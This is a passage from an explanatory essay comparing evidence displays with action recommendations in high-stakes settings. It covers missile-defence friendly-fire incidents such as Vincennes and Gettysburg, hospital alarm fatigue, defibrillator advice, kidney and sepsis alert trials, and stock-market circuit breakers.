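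Weapon Safe might well have saved White, if the tactical director only meant to prepare, but it would not have saved Main and Williams because, according to the British board, the Patriot crew decided to fire. Preventing that kind of error depends on whether the person approving the shot has a reason to doubt the symbol. Hawley reports that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong, has added checks on decisions to fire, and uses incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question its classifications.

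The Army did not lengthen the training much, however, and as of 2017 it still moved soldiers on before they became fully proficient. Hawley's team had tested a course built around repeated practice on difficult cases, with good results. The Army bought some of the extra training equipment but largely left the teaching as it was. In tests of later Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

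## Vincennes and Gettysburg, where the crew drew the conclusion from the display

The Navy's Aegis system relied more on people to identify targets than Patriot did. In 1988 it tracked aircraft and displayed their position, speed and height, but it could not tell what type they were. The crew had to decide whether a track was an airliner or a fighter, which makes Aegis one of the closest real examples of an evidence display under time pressure. The crews of two Aegis cruisers, Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024, drew the wrong conclusion and fired.

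### Seven minutes from takeoff to impact

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airlines and Iran's air force. Seven minutes later, two missiles from Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the engagement almost to the second from the ship's data tapes. Times in this table are in Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles.

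| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles | About 4,000 feet | Vincennes sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | A crew member reports a possible F-14 fighter, and one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | About 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
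| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, crew members start to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles | About 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it on the gunboats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment around the control room. Rogers already had permission to shoot when the aircraft reached 20 miles, provided he warned it first. He waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar.

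### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb until the missile hit | Descending; 7,800 feet in a message sent afterwards |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing; 445 knots in the same message |
| Transponder code | Mode III, which any aircraft can use, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s |
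| Path | Inside its airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre | Off its route and moving into position to attack |

The F-14 code probably came from a different aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor had a separate panel that queried transponders and picked up replies from a chosen area. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area did not move with the plane, so the panel was still picking up replies from the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal unusually far. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner, but the supervisor announced the code over the intercom, and another crew member put the label "F-14" on the large shared screen.

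The altitude is harder to explain. The large screen could not show it, so officers read it from a small panel of figures on their consoles, and nothing showed whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, sometimes in their heads.

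The reports of descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the aircraft's range and altitude over the intercom. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused the two figures, or given only the range, which others then mistook for altitude. A number falling from 15 to 9 would be normal if it was an approaching airliner's distance in miles, but alarming if it was the altitude in thousands of feet.

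Another explanation is that some of the crew may have read a different aircraft's data. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number. Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, which a nearby frigate, Sides, was using for it. Minutes later, 4474 belonged to an American jet far to the southeast. According to *Machine Failing*, naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway suggested that crew members who asked about 4474 received data from that jet as it was coming in to land on a carrier. Fogarty's timeline gives her some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a different mix-up, in which two aircraft would have shared the number 4131, but that does not exclude Dotterway's explanation.

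One crew member added to the puzzle by recalling an altitude reading of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away. Aegis did record that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

### Did the crew see what they expected?

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously changed the data to fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one that holiday weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April.

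The US Navy had also, in effect, lowered its threshold for firing after missing a real threat. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate Stark by mistake, and new rules afterwards emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

*Machine Failing* cites later examinations that blame information overload and awkward displays instead of a shared bias. The timing fits that view fairly well. The range and altitude figures that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some three minutes after the crew had started calling it an F-14, so belief alone would have taken a long time to distort them. The crew were also struggling with their controls. The officer coordinating air defence repeatedly pressed "engage" without choosing a weapon, and another operator asked for a guidance radar more than twenty times before the officer completed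 the authorisation. But a shared bias could still fit the timing, because a fighter need not descend until it attacks, and the expectation of an attack might therefore have affected the altitude reports only at the end.

The crew of Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, provide a rough comparison. They tracked the same aircraft on their own equipment, without a gun battle to distract them, and saw it climbing. Two of them identified it as an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims, though the officer they told did not remember hearing that. The captain of Sides judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. So the crew had seen the climb correctly, but that had not settled what the aircraft was.

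Much of the other evidence could not show whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter either. An airliner bound for Dubai would also leave Bandar Abbas, head towards Vincennes and emit no fighter radar signal. It might well fail to answer the warnings too. Some of them went out on a military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they meant. Each of these facts was about as likely with an airliner as with a fighter, so together they should have changed the odds very little.

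A sailor checked the airline timetable to see whether the aircraft was a scheduled flight, but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

Three senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, since Rogers would have had to treat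 an "assumed enemy" the same way.

If Crowe was right, the label the aircraft received within seconds of takeoff had much of the effect of a recommendation. The label came from a standing instruction to mark every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, whatever else the radar showed. Crist ordered a correction to that instruction.

Rogers also received a recommendation, but from a person. His air warfare adviser did not check the altitude on the console in front of him before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending and advising Rogers to fire. The adviser told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people before and found them reliable. Rogers therefore received bad advice even though Aegis had supplied good evidence that the aircraft was climbing.

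### The Navy designs a better display

Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screen and asked the Navy to find a way to make the transponder panel follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending and to separate crucial information from the rest.

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris recount that the Office of Naval Research also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to the Vincennes and Stark incidents. The two incidents involved opposite errors, so a display that only made officers quicker or slower to fire would have helped with one and made the other more likely.

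*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype built around two ways experienced people make decisions. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer recognises a familiar kind of situation and thinks of the response that usually goes with it. In explanation-based reasoning, she builds a story to explain the evidence. The prototype's six modules combined the data for her, so she had less to remember and work out. It was closer to displaying evidence than to recommending action, because it was meant to improve her picture of the situation.

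On the Vincennes, such a display might have drawn attention to the conflict between the aircraft's steady climb and the theory that it was an attacking fighter. It could also have made that false theory more convincing if it had treated the F-14 code as correct.

The design process differed from that of Aegis as much as the display did. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements for Aegis, then came back for a single meeting of a few hours. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) describes extensive involvement by subject-matter experts, along with research on how people make tactical decisions and where their attention and memory fall short.

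The programme's baseline tests measured how officers performed with the systems they already had. Teams worked through simulated peacekeeping encounters close to shore, and researchers studied their errors. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the existing systems served even experienced officers poorly. This was a good reason to build something better, but the baseline tests cannot show whether the prototype improved decisions or how it would have compared with a system that recommended actions.

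Better displays were also only part of the answer. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* sets out plans to study decision support and training together in the last part of the programme.

### Gettysburg and the jets that were still in the air

In December 2024 Gettysburg was helping protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had repeatedly attacked American ships. Early on 22 December, local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

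The crew lacked reliable evidence that the jets were friendly. According to Marine Corps Times, Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share data, had been deteriorating for weeks. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also failed repeatedly, and the carrier's strike group had done little about it. Link 16 went down for about three hours on the night of the accident, but that outage alone cannot explain the mistake, because the network came back more than two hours before Gettysburg fired.

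The crew also wrongly believed that both systems were working properly and that every friendly aircraft had landed. They marked the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and someone then misidentified one as an anti-ship cruise missile. As with the Tornado in 2003, the lack of a friendly reply was weak evidence, but only someone who knew the equipment was faulty could allow for that.

TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, so two more missiles would not have seemed unusual.

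The first jet's crew thought Gettysburg was shooting at a drone until they saw the missile turn towards them. They ejected just before it destroyed their aircraft. The second missile followed another jet until its motor burned out, and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Gettysburg had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Better evidence was available elsewhere in the strike group. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, as the shooting began, the group's military lawyer noticed the symbols for friendly aircraft on what others had identified as a missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to order Gettysburg to cease fire. An immediate order might have come too late for the first jet, but it would have given the third some protection.

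Limited joint training helps explain why nobody corrected the error sooner. Gettysburg and Truman had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that their joint training had lasted only two days. The investigators found that Gettysburg's captain had a poor understanding of the situation and that the control room team could not help him understand it better. In its summary, which TWZ published, the Navy also blames a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

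### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

The United States has lost more aircraft to friendly fire during its war with Iran. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation, and Jennings's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) noted that officials had not named the Kuwaiti unit that fired. On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash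 over the Middle East* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said American forces had fired on the jet, though it remained unclear whether they hit it. The full investigation is continuing. The official statements do not describe what the people who fired saw on their screens, so neither incident is evidence for or against any kind of decision aid.

### What a recommendation would have inherited

An evidence display fails when its evidence is wrong or missing, or when people misread it. Software that recommends an action from the same tracks can avoid the misreading, but not the wrong or missing evidence.

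Misread data can do more damage than missing data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew gives an aircraft a 25 percent chance of being hostile before considering its altitude, and that five in six attackers descend at this distance while five in six airliners climb. Without altitude data, the chance stays at 25 percent. A climb should lower it to about 6 percent, but a crew that mistakes the climb for a descent will raise it to about 63 percent. If the crew's threshold for firing is 50 percent, it should shoot only if it has misread the climb.

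Software reading the Aegis tracks would have detected that Flight 655 was climbing, but whether it would have recommended holding fire depends on its rules. Vincennes already had a rule that automatically labelled certain unknown aircraft as assumed enemies, but only if they flew at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 knots or faster. The airliner was far below both limits, so the rule would not have flagged it. The rule would also have missed the fighter the crew feared, an Iranian F-14, which typically flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol.

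A rule broad enough to cover the fighter would have needed another way to distinguish it from an airliner, and Aegis could not identify aircraft types. If its designers had copied the Navy's instruction to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, the software might have recommended firing on an approaching aircraft that ignored warnings, even if it had read every number correctly.

On Gettysburg, software would have started with the same "unknown" tags and unreliable identification equipment. It could have helped without recommending an action, by reporting what other records showed, such as which jets had taken off and not yet landed, and by warning the crew that the lack of a friendly reply meant little while the equipment was faulty.

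Rogers and his adviser might both have overlooked a written recommendation to hold fire, because Rogers had his screen set to the gunboats and his adviser did not look at the altitude figure in front of him. A spoken "climbing" every few seconds would have been harder to ignore. It would also have contradicted the intercom reports of a descent during the 20 to 30 seconds between the first one and the decision to fire.

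## Hospital alarms, alerts and devices that give orders

Repeating a warning aloud works only while people still listen to it. Hospital staff hear so many alarms that they learn to ignore some, including a few important ones.

Medical equipment ranges from devices that only report evidence to devices that give orders. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit, and the nurse has to work out why. Prediction alerts estimate a patient's risk of a problem such as a dangerous infection, and some also suggest tests or treatment. An automated external defibrillator (AED), found in many stations and offices, analyses the heart rhythm of somebody who has collapsed and tells a bystander whether to give an electric shock.

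### Why nurses stop hearing alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. The researchers put this at 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8 percent were false.

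Many of the true alarms needed no response either. The monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can become fatal, 168 times, but 93 percent of these episodes ended too soon to need treatment. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older count from a children's intensive care unit, where staff logged 2,176 alarms in a week. Only 119, or 5.5 percent, led to a change in treatment.

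Low base rates explain much of this, as they do in missile warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has a dangerous heart rhythm in one hour out of 1,000. A monitor that catches 99 percent of these episodes and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other hours will give about 20 false alarms for every true one.

Hospitals also choose sensitive limits, because a wasted visit to a bedside does little harm. If missing a cardiac arrest is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold formula justifies an alarm whenever the chance of an arrest is above about 0.1 percent. But the formula treats each alarm separately, and a nurse who has answered 20 needless alarms may be slow to answer the next. If each needless alarm raised the chance of missing a later arrest by 1 in 500, it would do as much harm as three wasted visits, counting the visit itself, and the right threshold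 would triple to about 0.3 percent.

In 2010 a patient at an American medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*.

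The hospital's own settings caused some of the excess. It had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from the manufacturer's 150 beats a minute to 130. It had also changed the silent message for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, to a beep. Some patients have atrial fibrillation all the time, so their monitors kept beeping about a condition the staff already knew about. But the hospital had also reduced the alarm for very short runs of ventricular tachycardia from continual beeping to a single beep.

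Drew and colleagues recommend that atrial fibrillation trigger an alarm only when it starts or stops, and that alarms for some other measurements have adjustable delays. A delay long enough for brief runs of ventricular tachycardia to end on their own would have silenced about 156 of the 168 true alarms and delayed the other dozen. The researchers observed only one set of settings, so they cannot tell from their data whether patients would have been safer with different ones.

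Better software could also have rejected many false alarms without delay. The nurse scientists judged an alarm for a stopped heart false if the patient's blood pressure had not dropped, or if any of the seven available electrical traces still showed a heartbeat. The bedside equipment had usually already collected this evidence, much as the warning centres of 1979 had direct data from the satellites.

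### What makes a defibrillator's orders work

The AED also reads heart rhythms, but it gives orders. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, studied a model that the Paris Fire Brigade used on 285 people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. It works in this order:

1. The rescuer attaches two pads to the patient's chest and stands clear while the AED analyses the rhythm for about five seconds.
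2. If the heart is in ventricular fibrillation, quivering instead of pumping, the AED calls for a shock. It also does so for some very fast rhythms. For other rhythms it calls for chest compressions without a shock.
3. The rescuer gives compressions for up to two minutes. After about a minute, this model starts to check the rhythm while the compressions continue.
4. If that check suggests that fibrillation has returned, the rescuer stops for a five-second confirmation and gives another shock if the AED calls for one. Otherwise compressions continue until the two minutes are up.

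Conventional AEDs check the heart rhythm only every two minutes. An earlier check is useful because fibrillation returns in more than half of patients after a successful first shock, usually within a minute.

| Heart rhythm | Right decision | How often the AED was right | American Heart Association goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | 657 of 692 (94.9%) | Above 90% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 16 of 16 (100%) | Above 99% |
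| No electrical activity | No shock | 617 of 619 (99.7%) | Above 95% |
| Other rhythms that a shock would not help | No shock | 1,077 of 1,085 (99.3%) | Above 95% |

The two-stage check shows that a few extra seconds can be worth taking to give the rescuer a much more reliable order. Compressions disturb the electrical signal, and the first stage wrongly flagged 117 of 1,465 rhythms that did not need a shock. The confirmation stage rejected 114 of these. Each unnecessary confirmation interrupted compressions for about ten seconds, and 28 percent of the patients who had the early check went through at least one.

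An AED's advice to shock can be reliable even when few patients need a shock. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children, included 1,600 recordings, of which only 85 showed a rhythm that needed one. The AED missed nine of these and wrongly advised a shock three times, so 76 of the 79 shocks it advised (96 percent) were correct. By contrast, only about 11 percent of the intensive care alarms that Drew and colleagues checked were true.

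Part of the difference is that a rescuer connects an AED only to somebody who has collapsed, while a bedside monitor runs all day on every patient. The collapse makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely before the software analyzes anything. The collapsed person is also lying still with nobody touching them, whereas a patient brushing their teeth can set off a monitor. Accuracy also depends on which rhythm the device is trying to detect. Among the six types of intensive care alarm that Drew's team checked, the one for ventricular fibrillation was the most accurate, at 68.7 percent, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*.

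An AED decides only whether to shock, and researchers can test its decisions on each kind of rhythm separately. The heart association has also published the trade-off it accepts between errors. Under its goals, an AED may miss up to one in ten cases of fibrillation but should shock fewer than one in a hundred normal rhythms. Most bystanders cannot read a heart trace, so studying one would help them little and would delay treatment. The longer fibrillation lasts, the lower the chance of restarting the heart.

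Mistakes are also easier to correct than in air defence, where a Patriot crew that fires by mistake cannot undo it. If the AED misses fibrillation, it checks again within about two minutes, and compressions keep some blood moving in the meantime.

The Paris figures are better evidence of how well the software works than of how reliably people obey it. The rescuers were professionals, whereas a frightened bystander might hesitate or place the pads badly. All the patients had needed a shock at the first analysis, and some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. Designers can also remove the last human step. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes a hospital device, tried on 117 patients, that can give the shock itself under conditions doctors set in advance.

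### From evidence to advice in three kidney trials

Most hospital alerts give staff hours rather than seconds to act, and the actions they prompt are less certain to help. One example is the alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15 percent of hospital patients, causes no symptoms at first and often goes unnoticed. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, and his collaborators tested three kinds of help in succession, each closer to a recommendation than the last.

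The first trial, reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), used an evidence display. Whenever clinicians opened the record of a patient with acute kidney injury, a pop-up showed the diagnosis and linked to a list of low-risk tests, but it gave no advice specific to that patient. For about half of the 6,030 patients, the computer logged the alert without displaying it.

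Clinicians who saw the alert ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests, but their patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 20.9 percent of those without.

But at the two hospitals that did not train doctors, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 without alerts (8.6 percent). Wilson and colleagues tested several explanations, including extra fluids, other medicines and the number of other alerts, but none accounted for the difference. The researchers suggested that alerts might have distracted staff from more important care or made them feel obliged to do something.

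Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, and deaths at the teaching hospitals were slightly lower with alerts. Even so, the ethics boards had allowed the trial to proceed without patients' consent because an informational alert seemed almost harmless. A display that doesn't recommend an action can still change what busy people do, and not always for the better.

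The second trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), limited the alert to patients taking certain drugs that can harm the kidneys. The alert gave clinicians specific drugs to reconsider, and they stopped more of them. Slightly fewer patients died, but the difference may be due to chance.

The third trial, *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024), tested full recommendations written by people. A doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each new case and wrote advice for that patient, usually within about an hour. They did this for all 4,003 patients but delivered the advice for only half, so the researchers could also count how often clinicians took the same actions without receiving the advice.

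Clinicians carried out 33.8 percent of the delivered recommendations within a day, and 24.3 percent of the undelivered ones. The advice therefore changed roughly one recommended action in ten. It affected drugs and diagnostic tests most, and fluids hardly at all. Patients again did no better. In the group whose clinicians received the advice, 19.8 percent died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 18.4 percent under usual care.

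Wilson (2025), in *A Trial of a "Kidney Action Team" for Hospitalized Patients*, gives four reasons why an alert can fail. The clinician may already know about the problem, may not care about it, may have nothing specific to do, or may do something that makes no difference. A recommendation gives the clinician something specific to do, but that action may still make no difference. Doctors have no proven treatment for most acute kidney injury, so these trials cannot show that recommendations are useless where a good treatment exists.

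A trial at the University of Chicago went further and sent a specialist in person. A machine-learning score identified 180 patients at risk of acute kidney injury, and half of them received a structured consultation. The specialist spoke with the patient's own team within six hours and made recommendations on fluids, drugs and other care, according to *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*. But the visits did not prevent a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail, as ACDIS reported in *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* (2026).

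Studies without random assignment had been more encouraging. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten such trials of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better results for patients. Three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some possible harm. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

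### Warnings of sepsis and decline

Alerts have a better chance of helping with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because antibiotics can treat the cause. The largest randomised test is SCREEN, described in Critical Care Reviews. It covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The computer raised an alert if a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Clinicians first received only evidence, a message that sepsis was possible, and then a checklist that recommended tests, fluids and antibiotics.

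Treatment changed more than in the first kidney trial. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4 percent received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards that displayed the alert, compared with 6.8 percent on other wards. The share given new antibiotics was also higher on wards that displayed it, at 80.8 percent compared with 72.2 percent. Physicians still failed to acknowledge the alert for more than a quarter of the patients whose alerts were displayed, although the system required them to.

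SCREEN's effect on deaths depends on a statistical adjustment. The raw death rates were almost equal, at 3.2 percent with alerts and 3.1 percent without. All the wards started without alerts and added them in stages, so more of the patients with alerts were treated in the later months of the COVID-19 pandemic. These patients were more likely to have COVID-19 (11.8 percent against 5.2 percent) or a weakened immune system. After adjusting for calendar time and differences between wards, the researchers found that alerts reduced the risk of death by 15 percent. This result is plausible, but a different adjustment might change it.

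The alerts may also have done harm. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but more needed dialysis or emergency resuscitation, and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics make more likely.

AI alerts have sped up treatment in smaller trials. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The same review describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist's involvement may have mattered as much as the warning.

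The most striking reduction in deaths came with CONCERN, a machine-learning system that displays evidence. It analyzes how often and when nurses check on a patient, since nurses watch more closely when something worries them. The whole care team sees the result as an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. NEJM Journal Watch reported that in a trial with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, 0.55 percent of patients died in units with the score, compared with 0.95 percent in the others.

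If that result holds up, the most likely reason is that the score gave doctors information they didn't already have. A kidney alert repeats a blood test result already in the patient's record, while CONCERN alerts doctors to a nurse's unease that they might otherwise learn of much later. But the trial assigned whole units rather than individual patients, so differences between units could explain part of the gap.

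Here are the largest trials side by side. The death rates are with the alert, score or advice and then without it.

| Trial | What clinicians received | Patients or admissions | Did care change? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | Evidence, with a link to optional tests | 6,030 | Slightly | 8.9% v 8.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | Evidence that pointed to particular drugs | 5,060 | Yes, clinicians stopped more drugs | 10.0% v 11.2% (no clear difference) |
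| Aklilu and colleagues | Recommendations from a doctor and a pharmacist | 4,003 | Yes, mostly tests and drugs | 9.6% v 9.2% (no clear difference) |
| SCREEN, in Critical Care Reviews | Evidence, then recommended steps | 60,055 | Yes, more tests, fluids and antibiotics | 3.2% v 3.1% (lower after adjustment) |
| CONCERN, in NEJM Journal Watch | Evidence, as an hourly risk score | About 60,000 | Shorter hospital stays | 0.55% v 0.95% |

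In the kidney trials, recommendations changed treatment more than evidence alone did, but nothing in the table suggests that they save more lives. The trials studied different illnesses, and none compared evidence alone with the same evidence plus a recommendation. They also allowed far more time than the 30 seconds the trauma clinicians had.

A wider review by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, was also inconclusive. It found 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for signs that they are getting worse. Compared with standard care, the odds of death were 9% lower with rule-based alerts and 22% higher with predictive models, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The main estimates used only 13,716 observations, too few to have included SCREEN or CONCERN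 in full.

### What hospitals can measure

Counting how often staff override an alert is easy, but an override may be correct. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on 2,906 patients flagged by an AI system that predicts cardiac arrest. Clinicians did not reassess or treat 51.6 percent of them within a day. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among the patients they did reassess or treat. But clinicians chose which patients to see, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since published a plan for a randomised trial of this kind of system, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

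Silent alerts solve the problem because the computer logs an alert for every patient but displays it for only some, so researchers can see what would have happened without it. Aklilu and colleagues did the same with advice. A hospital could use this method to compare a risk estimate alone with the same estimate plus a recommended treatment, counting deaths, unnecessary treatments and delays in both groups. It could also try several alarm limits and keep the one that works best with the staff it has. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose setting an AI system's threshold by the workload its alarms create.

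Nuclear warning produces too few cases for a trial like Wilson's. Wilson's team calculated that they needed 5,024 patients to detect a one-fifth reduction in bad outcomes, and they enrolled more than that at six hospitals in under two years. In 1979 and 1980, there were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. At that rate, a trial would take almost 1,900 years to collect as many cases, and all of them would be false alarms unless there was a real attack.

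Air defence units could borrow part of the method by running new classification software silently beside the system in use and checking its labels afterwards against flight records. Thousands of friendly flights would soon show how often the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Real missiles are too rare in most places to show how many it would miss, so the armed forces would still have to estimate that from tests and simulations.

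## Trading halts, where the machine stops the clock

A stock exchange can stop the events it is monitoring, which a hospital or a missile crew cannot do. If prices fall too far in one day, a circuit breaker suspends trading under a fixed rule. The pause gives people time to find out why prices fell and decide what they are willing to pay. The circuit breaker does more than report evidence, but it doesn't recommend buying or selling.

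The Federal Register (2011), where the US government publishes its rules, calls trading halts a speed bump for very rapid falls. They are not meant to keep prices up, and prices can still settle lower afterwards.

### The current American rules

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its level at the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three triggers:

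| Fall in the S&P 500 | When the trigger applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | All trading in shares and options stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13 percent | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | The same again |
| 20 percent | Any time in the trading day | Trading stops until the next day |

Each of the first two triggers can halt trading only once a day, so after a halt at 7 percent, the next comes at 13 percent.

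People can still send, change and cancel many kinds of orders during a halt, but the exchange does not match buyers with sellers. It then holds an auction to find a single price at which each stock can resume trading. On one of NYSE's electronic exchanges, if that price falls outside a set range, software widens the range and tries again five minutes later. The halt therefore lasts until there is an acceptable price, which may take longer than 15 minutes.

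A separate rule covers single stocks. CertFuel, an exam-preparation site, summarises its main numbers. It works like this:

1. Software averages the stock's price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others. Many of the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. No exchange may trade the stock at a price outside the band.
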